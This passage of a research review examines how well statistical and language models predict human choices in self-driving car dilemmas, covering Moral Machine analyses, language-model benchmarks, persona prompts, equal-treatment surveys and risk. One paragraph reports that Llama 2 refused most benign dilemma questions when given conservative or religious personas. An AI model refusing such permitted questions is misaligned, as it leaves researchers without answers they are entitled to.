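To test the cultural claim, researchers would run the same simulation in Britain and China, with each country's own ratings as well as the American ones. If the Chinese ratings predicted Chinese choices no better than the American ratings did, that would be much stronger evidence of shared values. The pairs should include many close choices, such as a child against an elderly person. Researchers could estimate each country's response bias from one group of participants and use it to predict the choices of another group.

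Varying how carefully people decide would help identify the kind of bias. *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics* (2018) explains that requiring more evidence before a decision should shrink a starting-point bias but enlarge one that affects every step. Similarly, *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (2024) finds that in large groups of independent random walks, the earliest decisions reflect only the starting points and the latest do not depend on them. Sütfeld and colleagues found an omission bias in virtual driving that disappeared when people had less time, the opposite of what we would expect from a starting-point bias. However, accidental errors may have hidden the bias.

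A crash also imposes a deadline, unlike the experiments in Britain and China. A driver who is still undecided at impact has stayed on course by default. Slow decisions would then look like a preference for inaction, so the model would need to include the time limit before it could be used to compare response biases between two countries.

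## Language models as predictors of human choices

The models described so far learned from people's answers to dilemmas. Language models such as GPT-4 learn mostly from general text and can answer a driving dilemma without any such training. Researchers test them in two ways that are easy to confuse. They either ask the model what the car should do and compare its answers with people's, or ask it what percentage of a population chose each outcome.

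A language model is predicting human choices in the strict sense only when it is asked to estimate how people would choose, rather than what the car should do. A model that always spares the younger party when asked what the car should do may still correctly estimate that 75% of people would do so. A model whose own answers look human may also be bad at estimating how people split.

### Asking what the car should do

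In Takemoto's procedure, a program generates 10,000 dilemmas by randomly combining the nine attributes of the Moral Machine. It describes the two outcomes in words as "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the language model must pick one. Takemoto then calculates the model's nine AMCEs and their distance from the human ones.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models this way, using between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas for each. For comparison, choosing by coin flip would make every AMCE zero, which is a distance of about 1.1 from the human profile.

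| Model | Version tested | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 2024 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | May and August 2024 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.9–1.0 |
| *Coin* | | *1.1* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2024 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2024 | 2.0 |

The median distance from human judgments was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones, so the typical open-source model was no closer than random choice. Open-source models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) also had a median of 0.9.

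A model can do worse than a coin flip only if its choices show preferences that people lack or greatly exaggerate the ones people have. The two small Gemma 2 models saved the smaller group about 70% of the time. They saved humans over pets about as often as people do, so this result was not simply due to mixing up who would die.

The better models mostly leaned the same way as people but by different amounts. Here are approximate shares for GPT-4o, converted from its AMCEs:

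| Choice | People | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80% | 95% |
| Larger group over smaller | 80% | 85% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 70% | 90% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 55% | over 75% |
| Women over men | 55% | 55% |
| Younger over older | 75% | 60% |
| Athletes over large people | 60% | 45% |

GPT-4 also overweighted species, legality and pedestrians. It saved the larger group more than 95% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did, and favoured women more strongly than people do.

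Some of this exaggeration would appear even in a model with ordinary human values. The human figure of 80% for species is an average over people who disagree and sometimes click the wrong option by mistake. A language model is more like one consistent respondent who answers thousands of dilemmas. Suppose a model matched people exactly on seven attributes but always saved humans over pets and the larger group over the smaller. It would agree with the majority on both attributes, but its distance would be about 0.57, almost the same as GPT-4's best score.

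Consistency cannot explain why age affects GPT-4o's choices less than people's, or why the model slightly favours large people over athletes. Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models learn principles such as protecting the vulnerable and apply them too rigidly. That would fit the results for pedestrians and large people, and perhaps the weak preference for the young, since elderly people are vulnerable too.

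Updates could change a model's results drastically. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash saved passengers over pedestrians about 85% of the time, and the next version saved pedestrians about 85% of the time. The distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1. A distance measured for one version of a model is therefore a poor guide to the next version's.

### How much size helps

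In January 2026, Takemoto extended the tests to 75 model configurations, with sizes from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. If $S$ is a model's size and $D$ its distance from people, the best-fitting curve was

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Multiplying the model size by ten multiplies the distance by $10^{-0.10}$, or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large.

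Model size explained half of the variance in log distance. After Takemoto allowed for size and model family, the typical scatter around the line was still about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size, so a well-chosen small model could easily match people better than a poorly chosen large one.

On the fitted line, the distance from human preferences is about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.1 for 10 billion and 0.7 for 1 trillion. A typical model therefore needs about 10 billion parameters to come as close to human preferences as choosing by coin flip would. Below that size, much of the improvement must come from losing preferences that people do not share.

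Takemoto also tested models that reason at length before they answer, limiting the test to 5,000 dilemmas because these models are slow. Their judgments were closer to people's than those of other models, especially among small models. The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance from human judgments by 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears by about 550 billion.

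These results do not establish that size itself is the cause. Larger models usually also receive more computing power and better training. Takemoto also had to rely on published estimates of the size of proprietary models. Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend.

### Asking what people chose

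*SIMBENCH* tests prediction directly. Hu and colleagues converted 2,073 Moral Machine dilemmas into text, with answers from 492,921 people and an average of about 4,600 answers per dilemma. The benchmark uses a sample of 500 dilemmas. In the prompt, the researchers describe the Moral Machine website, tell the model that it is a group of the site's users, and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option. Models not trained to follow instructions can't reliably answer this question, so the researchers instead use the probability that these models assign to each answer.

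If $q_i$ is the predicted share for a dilemma and $p_i$ the true share, the rescaled score is

$$S_i = 100\left(1-\frac{|q_i-p_i|}{\text{average of } |0.5-p_j| \text{ over all dilemmas}}\right)$$

The model's final score is the average of these, with 100 for perfect predictions and 0 for saying 50% every time.

The table gives the results for the five best configurations on the whole benchmark, which combines 20 datasets on subjects from personality to economic choices. All the models came out in the first half of 2025. The middle column gives results for the three trolley problems that Awad and colleagues put to people in 42 countries.

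| Model | Whole benchmark | Trolley problems | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 70.7 | −38.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 39.5 | 61.7 | −56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 59.1 | −47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.5 | 44.0 | −28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 32.9 | 55.2 | −11.4 |

All five language models would have done better on the Moral Machine dataset by answering 50% to every question. It was the worst of the 20 datasets for most of them. The model with the lowest overall score did best on it, so being good at predicting people in general did not help.

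A model can get a negative score even if it picks the correct majority. Suppose that 70% of people choose the more popular outcome in every dilemma. A prediction of 50% is then off by 20 points, and a score of −38.2 means an average error of about 28 points. A model could get that score by predicting 98% for the majority outcome each time, or by predicting only 42%. The first model would be useful for guessing individual answers, while the second would do worse than chance. Because the published score is the same for both, it would help to report accuracy as well.

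Overconfidence is a plausible cause, because related models exaggerate human preferences when asked what the car should do. Hu and colleagues found a similar general pattern when they compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but lowered them on the most divisive ones. It began to lower scores at about 0.8 on a scale of disagreement (normalised entropy) from 0 to 1. For a question with two answers, that is a split of 76% to 24%. People split more evenly than this on many Moral Machine dilemmas.

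Simple models trained on people's answers predict much better than the language models do. The additive model with 22 weights that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to dilemmas between pedestrians had a log loss of about 0.53, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. The comparison with the language models is not entirely fair, because the additive model had learned from millions of answers to similar dilemmas and the language models received none in the prompt. Still, anyone who already had Moral Machine data would have had little reason to use one of these language models instead.

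Step-by-step reasoning worsened Claude's Moral Machine score by 18 points, although it had brought the models Takemoto tested closer to human choices. The results are compatible because the tasks differ, and the largest models Takemoto tested gained little from reasoning. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes a model overestimate how rationally people deliberate.

The full benchmark also divides the Moral Machine answers by country, but the published scores pool everyone, so they don't show whether a model can distinguish Japanese respondents from Mexican ones. Hu and colleagues tested predictions about specific groups on five large social surveys instead. The five configurations in the table scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when asked about a group than when asked about the whole population. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious people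 are, and little more than 1 point for men and women. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

### Giving a model a nationality or a party

In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as a particular kind of person, with prompts that began, for example, "You are a progressive person". They used 14 personas in seven opposing pairs and compared the answers under each with those of the matching group of Moral Machine respondents. For nationality, they combined ten Western and ten Eastern countries. The models were GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-3.5 (June 2023) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

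The table gives the distance between each persona and the people it was meant to imitate. The first row compares the model without a persona to all respondents.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Western nationality | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Eastern nationality | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Conservative | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Progressive | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.26 |

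All six distances are lower than without a persona, which suggests that nationality helps, but the first row is the wrong baseline for this question. If Eastern respondents are closer to GPT-4o's usual answers, the distance would fall even if the persona did nothing. A better test would compare the model's answers, with and without the persona, to those of the same Eastern group, and check whether the Eastern persona matches Eastern respondents better than the Western one does.

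Another reason for doubt is that GPT-3.5's choices moved closer to people's with 13 of the 14 personas, including opposites such as old and young. Perhaps any reminder to answer like a person improves the match, whichever person it describes. GPT-4o started out closer to people's choices, and only six of the 14 personas brought it closer than its baseline.

Political personas made GPT-4o less accurate. The preferences of its conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. Among real respondents, politics shifted none of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, which would keep the two groups within 0.3 of each other. The personas differed most on social status, where the progressive one reversed the model's usual preference and favoured people of lower status. Kim and colleagues found no such reversal in any human group. GPT-4o seems to have applied what progressives and conservatives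 say about inequality to crashes.

The results for Llama 2 are less reliable because it often refused to answer. Without a persona, it gave a valid answer to 93% of the dilemmas, but it did so for only 7% when answering as a conservative and 6% when answering as a very religious person.

Researchers can also vary the language of the question. Jin and colleagues translated the dilemmas into more than 100 languages, and Ahmad and Takemoto point to evidence that the same model has different moral biases in different languages. Such differences don't show that asking in Japanese improves predictions about Japan, because the answers would have to move towards those of Japanese respondents in particular. Language is also a rough substitute for country, since a question in Spanish could be aimed at Mexico or Spain. *SIMBENCH* uses English throughout, so its scores do not depend on how well a model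 knows other languages.

### Training on a moral theory or on human choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, changed GPT-4o's preferences by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a small set of examples. The examples came from economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. The researchers calculated the best strategy for two imaginary players, one who cares only about their own payoff and one who also considers, following Kant, what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They trained one version of the model on each player's reasoning and choices.

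They then asked both versions about self-driving cars. Both approved of the car saving more lives. But the self-interested version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when family members would be at risk inside it, while the Kantian version's stayed the same whoever the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently put other people ahead of itself in its answers.

Training on a few abstract games can change a model's answers about crashes in a direction the theory predicts. Because the training used no human choices, there is no particular reason for the answers to match those of a real population. A mixture of the two versions might match them if people combine self-interest with moral rules, but a modeller would still need human data to find the right mixture.

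Centaur, a language model trained directly on human choices from psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on the whole of *SIMBENCH*, compared with 1.2 for the untuned Llama model on which it is based. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored higher, at 16.6. Instruction tuning worked best where people agree, while Centaur was relatively stronger where they are divided. Hu and colleagues therefore expect the best predictors to combine the two methods. This could help with the Moral Machine, where many dilemmas divide people.

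### Why a model might match people

When a model's answers resemble people's, one possible reason is that its training data included text about the Moral Machine. The main result, that people favour humans, larger groups and the young, fits in one sentence, and a model that has learned it can apply it to any new dilemma. Takemoto considers it unlikely that models have memorised the test, because the program can generate a practically unlimited number of dilemmas and few of them would appear in the training data. This is a good argument against memorised answers to particular dilemmas, but a model could still have learned the main result.

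Takemoto, like Hu and colleagues, also argues that steady improvement with model size points to a real ability rather than memorisation. This is weaker evidence, because larger models can usually also memorise more of their training text.

The models' mistakes are more informative. GPT-4o reversed the published preference for athletes over large people and showed only a weak preference for the young, so it was not simply repeating the study's findings. Asking a model what the car should do doesn't call for those findings, but the *SIMBENCH* prompt does, since it names the website and asks about its users. All five configurations still did worse than always predicting 50%, so whatever their training data contained about the experiment did not give them accurate shares for individual dilemmas.

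The high scores on the trolley problems are harder to interpret. Philosophers and psychologists have written about these cases for decades, and the results from 42 countries are published, so the models' training data may have included people's usual answers. The scores may also be high because the cases are simpler, with no ages, occupations or traffic signals to weigh up. Fifteen test questions based on three problems are too few to separate the two explanations.

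Even without memorisation, models could learn common values from ordinary writing, in which people take it for granted that a child's life matters more than a cat's. Instruction tuning may then strengthen some of these values. Both effects would explain why models do best on choices between humans and pets and between many lives and few. They would also explain why models' answers on passengers versus pedestrians can reverse from one version to the next, because people write less and care less about that choice.

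These scores apply to models from 2023 to 2025. Later models may predict people much better, but they will also be harder to test fairly. Takemoto has put the human AMCEs on a public website next to those of the models, and Hu and colleagues have put the correct shares for their benchmark online, so newer models may have trained on the answers. A researcher could avoid this problem by collecting new human judgments after a model's training ends, preferably about characters the Moral Machine never included, and asking the model to predict the shares before publishing the results.

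## Forced choices and the wish for equal treatment

Participants in the Moral Machine had to pick one of two outcomes, so they could not answer that a feature such as age or gender should not count. A model can therefore predict their choices well and still be wrong about what people want. Suppose nearly everyone thinks cars should ignore gender, but most people would save the woman if they had to pick. A model fitted to their answers will give women a sizeable positive weight. That weight correctly describes how people break a tie, but it does not show whether they want cars to consider gender.

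### Three studies with an option for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, compared people who had to choose which group a self-driving car should save with people who could also choose equal treatment. Their first study analysed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, from samples that roughly matched each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone answered eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about one feature, such as age. A randomly selected group of 1,129 participants had only two options, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

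Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. A second group could also choose equal treatment, and 97.9% did, leaving only 2.1% who wanted cars to favour either sex. If the two groups held similar views, at least 85% of participants would save women when forced to choose but would rather have the car ignore gender.

Bigman and Gray report that the forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide effects. For gender, they matched more in direction than in size, because only about 55% of Moral Machine answers saved the women. A general question about men and women gives people nothing else to consider, so even a very slight preference can decide their answer. In a Moral Machine dilemma, the car's course or the crossing signal can outweigh that preference.

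*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives. It was less popular for age, at 77.3%, than for gender.

The second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, changed the third option to having the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), status (84.7%) and age (61.1%). But 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

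In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

This last question was also a forced choice, and neither car suited someone who wanted cars to save children but ignore gender and status. In the second study, 38.9% of participants wanted cars to favour one age group, yet only 10.1% of those in the third study chose the car that considered personal features. Both studies recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the two groups were probably similar. Many people seem to have rejected the car that considered personal features even though they wanted some of those features considered.

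### The reply and the slider data

The Moral Machine researchers answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the way researchers measure preferences affects the results, and that their own respondents could not state a wish for equality. But they objected to the wording of the first study, which used the word "kill" in the first two options and not in the third. An equally accurate third option would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

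The second study's wording did mention killing, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. (The journal printed "by 16 percentage points to 27%", but the accepted manuscript has the range, which fits the drop for age from 77.3% to 61.1%.) The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study also used a different kind of sample and had no British participants.

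Awad and colleagues also pointed out that Moral Machine respondents could ignore a feature. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so someone who thought cars should ignore age could decide by the car's course instead. If millions of people had done this, there would have been no age effect.

This is true if nearly everyone ignores age, but there can be a large age effect even when many people ignore it. Someone who ignores age will save the younger side about half the time. Respondents saved it about 75% of the time, which is what would happen if half of them ignored age and the other half always saved the young. For gender, they saved the favored side about 55% of the time, so as many as nine in ten could have ignored gender.

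The forced answers about gender are compatible with a widespread wish for equality, but those about age conflict with it. At most half of the Moral Machine's respondents can have ignored age, while 77.3% of participants in the first study with a third option wanted cars to ignore it. If the two populations are similar, at least a quarter of people want cars to ignore age but consider it themselves when they have to choose.

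The reply's main evidence came from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could help explain their decisions by setting nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who valued both equally could put it in the middle. The middle had no label that might have made it more attractive. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the dilemmas. More than 99% of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers 585,531 users to analyse.

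The sliders confirmed strong preferences for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally, with the most common position away from the middle in each case. They also confirmed that the preferences for staying on course, pedestrians, fit people and women were weak, as the most common position was the middle. The exception was social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that users would not want cars to act on.

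The most common position for the age slider was not exactly in the middle, so fewer than half of users can have put it there, compared with the 61% to 77% who chose equality in the surveys. But the sliders may understate the wish for equality, because they started from estimates based on each user's forced answers, and people tend to stay near a starting point. One slider stayed where it started for about two-thirds of users. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the sliders that users had moved, although those had also started from the estimates. For the four weak preferences, the middle could be the most common position without a majority choosing it, because the other answers were spread along the rest of the scale.

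### Several policies that ignore personal features

Paulo and colleagues argue that "equal treatment" is too vague to determine what a car should do. They prefer the term *impartiality*, which they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial if certain considerations, here the victims' personal characteristics, have no influence on it. Impartiality rules out some reasons for a decision, but the car still needs a rule for deciding.

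Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. If it chooses at random, each has a 50% chance of dying. If it always stays on course, the woman dies. Both rules ignore gender, but only the first gives the two people an equal chance of surviving. The table shows what the car would do under some impartial rules in this crash and two others.

| Rule | Woman ahead, man in the other lane | Three people ahead, one in the other lane | Mother and child ahead, with room to swerve into only one of them |
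|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay on course | The woman dies | Three die | Both die |
| Choose at random | Each has a 50% chance of dying | 50% chance that three die | One chance in three that both die |
| Save the most lives | No answer | One dies | Swerve, but no answer on which way |

A car could also combine rules, for example by saving as many people as possible and choosing at random when the numbers are equal.

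To find out whether people care about these differences, Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about three choices: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Each choice came up three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants picked the impartial option 76% of the time when the rule was inaction, 67% when it was random choice, and 61% when it was alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Participants never compared the rules directly. Some may also have picked inaction because they dislike making the car intervene, rather than because they care about impartiality.

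The three surveys together show how much the third option's wording matters for age:

| Third option | Gender | Status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | – | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 84.7% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (average of three) | 89.5% | 73.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, so the wording may not explain all of the decline. Still, a large majority wanted cars to ignore gender in every version, while the majority view on age reversed between versions. When the options named a specific rule, 58.8% of answers were to save the child.

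People are less willing to leave the outcome to chance when one group is larger. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, described an empty self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 American participants, 67.6% wanted it to kill the one and 30.6% wanted a random draw. The draw was more popular in a laboratory experiment with German students, who decided whether one person or two would lose money they had earned. Of the 52 students whose decisions were hypothetical, 35% chose the draw, compared with 46% of the 50 whose decisions counted. With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference between these two groups.

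Some people may choose a random draw to avoid responsibility. To test this, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to rate how moral each decision was. Half gave their highest rating to the person who randomised, and 46% gave it to the person who took money from only one participant. Many people therefore see the draw as morally right, but those who chose it may have had other reasons.

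### Adding a third answer to the model

The three-answer version of the logistic choice rule, which Gros and colleagues used for "no choice", can also handle impartiality. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of saving party A and party B, and $\lambda$ is the utility of treating them impartially, then

$$P(\text{impartial}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}}$$

In the first study by Bigman and Gray, 87.7% of participants saved women when forced to choose between women and men, which corresponds to a utility of 1.96 for saving women if saving men has a utility of 0. When equal treatment is also an option, the formula predicts that about 98% will choose it if $\lambda = 5.9$ and 11% if $\lambda = 0$. We can't tell which value is right from any number of forced choices, because both predict the same 87.7% when equal treatment is unavailable.

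A low weight on a feature cannot replace $\lambda$, because an average near zero can also result from opposite preferences that cancel out. In the Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, an extra passenger and an extra pedestrian had nearly equal average values, but only 20% of respondents always saved the larger group when the numbers differed.

The third answer, "no choice", which participants rarely gave, differs from an impartial rule because it doesn't specify what the car should do.

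Paulo and colleagues fitted a model to their driving data that in effect lets $\lambda$ vary with the person, the rule and the type of victim. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether a participant will pick the impartial option:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 4.83 + r + d + b_i$$

The rule term $r$ is 0 for inaction, −1.00 for random choice and −1.59 for alternation. The dilemma term $d$ is 0 for gender, −1.93 for status and −4.60 for age. The last term, $b_i$, is participant $i$'s general leaning towards or away from impartiality. For a participant with an average leaning ($b_i = 0$), the model predicts these chances of choosing the impartial option:

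| Dilemma | Stay on course | Choose at random | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 95% | 87% | 79% |
| Child or elderly person | 56% | 32% | 20% |

The shares in the whole sample were less extreme because participants differed a great deal. The standard deviation of $b_i$ is about 2.6, based on a rough calculation from the published percentages. In a choice between a child and an elderly person where the rule is inaction, someone one standard deviation above average has a 94% chance of choosing the impartial option, compared with 9% for someone one standard deviation below. A person's answers about gender and status should therefore help a lot in predicting their answer about age, which is a good reason to give each person a separate weight for impartiality, as hierarchical models do for other features.

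The regression is limited as a predictive model because it assumes that changing the rule has the same effect on the log odds in all three dilemmas and doesn't predict whom people save when they reject the impartial option. Paulo and colleagues used it to test for differences between conditions, not to predict held-out answers.

### What people do when they can't abstain

More detailed models of a third answer come from research on kidney allocation. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on their age, drinking habits and number of dependents. One group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so for 30% of its answers.

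Modellers can't convert such answers into forced choices by dropping the coin flips or by splitting them evenly between the two patients. Among people who had to choose, 83% of answers favoured the more popular patient. Dropping the coin flips gives 89%, and splitting them evenly gives 77%. Matching the forced result would require assigning about 71% of the coin flips to the more popular patient, so people who would rather flip a coin still seem to have a preference, as the forced answers about men and women also suggest. The three-answer formula above implies that dropping the coin flips should work, so it needs at least to allow for differences between people.

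In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for coin flips. People might flip a coin because the two patients have nearly equal utility, because both seem deserving, because neither does, or because each is better in some respects. Each explanation gives a different formula for the coin's utility. In the first, the coin has a fixed utility that is compared with the difference in utility between the patients. In the second, its utility rises with that of the less deserving patient.

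The researchers fitted each model to 20 answers from each person and tested it on another 20. Among the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the near-equality model was best for 27% and the model in which both patients seem deserving was best for 21%. A small neural network was best for 28% but overfitted badly for others, and its median log loss of 1.15 was worse than the 1.10 from giving all three answers equal probability. The two leading explanations scored 0.85 and 0.83. No single explanation fitted everyone, so designers of a driving model probably shouldn't assume that people choose impartiality only when the two parties seem equally valuable.

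The near-equality model also predicted forced choices better than the standard logistic model, with a log loss of 0.47 compared with 0.55. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the near-equality model's formula doubles the effect of any utility difference and the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1. With weights that small, the standard model may have been unable to represent people who answer very consistently.

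In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, language models fine-tuned on answers from the same kidney survey learned to choose a coin flip fairly often. But they missed more than three-quarters of the coin flips people chose, and most of the flips they predicted were for questions on which the person had picked a patient. A model can therefore match the overall share of people who want impartiality without correctly predicting who wants it or when.

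### Judgments about cases and judgments about policies

Survey respondents not only had the third option but also chose a general policy on a single feature, whereas Moral Machine participants judged particular crashes in which several features varied. Awad and colleagues say the two methods could be measuring one stable set of preferences, or different parts of a set that is inconsistent and not yet settled.

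Bigman and Gray illustrate the gap with race, which the Moral Machine left out. If it had forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have shown a racial bias. A model would need a weight for race to predict those answers accurately, but that weight would not mean that people wanted racist cars on the road.

Even judgments about policies depend on the question asked. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports a survey in which 330 people rated random decisions as the most just and morally right, although slightly more said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules. A modeller should therefore specify whether the model predicts a choice in a particular crash, the policy a person would choose, or how fair they think a policy is.

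A model could predict people's answers about both cases and policies by using the same feature weights for each, plus a weight for impartiality that it estimates only from policy answers. Testing it would require both kinds of answer from the same people. The Moral Machine's slider data nearly meet this requirement, because each of the 585,531 users first judged individual dilemmas and then set a general preference for each attribute. A researcher could fit the model to some users' dilemmas and sliders, then predict other users' sliders from their dilemmas alone. The sliders' starting positions would be the benchmark, since they were already a rough prediction of this kind. Collecting new data with every slider starting at a random position would be better still, because the forced choices could not then influence the policy answers through the starting point.

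## Predicting judgments in more realistic driving situations

Most of the weights in these models were estimated from the answers of people who looked at a picture or description of a crash, knew exactly who would die, and answered each question once. In real driving, people see events from the road, nobody knows the outcome in advance, and most situations never come close to killing anyone. A modeller who wants to use the weights outside the original experiments needs to know which of these differences matter.

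### From text to virtual reality

Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) presented traffic dilemmas in six ways across two experiments. In the first, 85 people saw some dilemmas as three-dimensional street scenes and others as text on a grey background. About half wore a virtual reality headset and had roughly four seconds to answer. The rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second experiment, all 93 participants wore headsets, with about four seconds to answer in some trials and 1.2 to 1.6 seconds in others.

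Participants favoured children and women in every condition, and the differences between conditions were small compared with these preferences. Switching from a screen to a headset had no clear effect, although the estimates for age were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect.

One weight did change in the second experiment. Elderly people had an overall weight of −6.9, and showing them in a street scene instead of describing them in text raised it by 4.6. Someone who reads the word "elderly" learns nothing else about the person, which may make age seem more important. But some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly figures from other adults in the scenes, so they may have misjudged people's ages. If so, a model that uses the correct labels would overestimate the effect of age on choices in a realistic scene.

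Severe time pressure weakened the effects of age, as it had weakened preferences in the 2017 driving simulation. Participants did not stay in their lane more often, so they were not just running out of time to respond. As in 2017, mistakes could explain some or all of the change.

Virtual reality makes a bigger difference in the footbridge problem. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one experiment, 70% of participants in virtual reality pushed the man off the bridge, but only 10% of those who read a description said they would. Other experiments found smaller gaps, such as 43% against 31%. In the footbridge problem, people weigh saving lives against a rule about using force, whereas in most traffic dilemmas they compare victims. Weights on the victims' characteristics may therefore carry over from text to virtual reality better than a weight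 on how the harm is caused.

The review also describes an experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could hit one pedestrian instead of five, 43% did. When they could avoid the five without hitting anyone else, only 62.5% did. The other drivers presumably did not want to hit five people, so a model that predicts what people do at the wheel needs to estimate how often they fail to carry out the choice they would make with more time.

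### When nobody knows who will die

In the Moral Machine, whoever the car hits is certain to die. Schuessler, in *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment*, is among those who have criticised how the experiment treats probability. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, object that research on unavoidable crashes sets the probability of a collision to one and considers only how bad it would be. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that its own dilemmas also have definite outcomes.

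The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* asks how a car should weigh a 10% chance of killing a child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. A model that ignores these probabilities compares only the values of the two people. With the made-up weights from the failed-brakes example, the child has a value of 1.8 and the pensioner 0.6. The utility difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that 77% of people will protect the child.

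A simple way to include probabilities is to multiply each value by the chance of losing it:

| Who the car endangers | Value | Chance of death | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.8 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Pensioner | 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 |

Endangering the child now has the smaller expected loss, and the model predicts that a slight majority (53%) will choose it. Protecting the child would have the smaller expected loss only if the child's value were more than five times the pensioner's.

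This calculation needs the ratio of the two values, which dilemmas between one child and one pensioner cannot provide. Values of 1.3 and 0.1 also differ by 1.2, so they give the same prediction when death is certain. But with these values, the expected losses would be 0.13 for the child and 0.05 for the pensioner, and the model would predict that most people protect the child. Some Moral Machine dilemmas can help estimate the ratio because they have unequal numbers on each side. If people were evenly split between saving one child and saving three pensioners, an additive model would give the child three times a pensioner's value. The Conversation therefore goes too far when it concludes that the Moral Machine offers no guidance on how much more people value one life than another.

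However, people may not multiply values by probabilities. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to imagine being the driver of a car and to program it either to swerve into a wall, endangering themselves, or to continue towards five pedestrians. The risk was a chance of serious injury or death.

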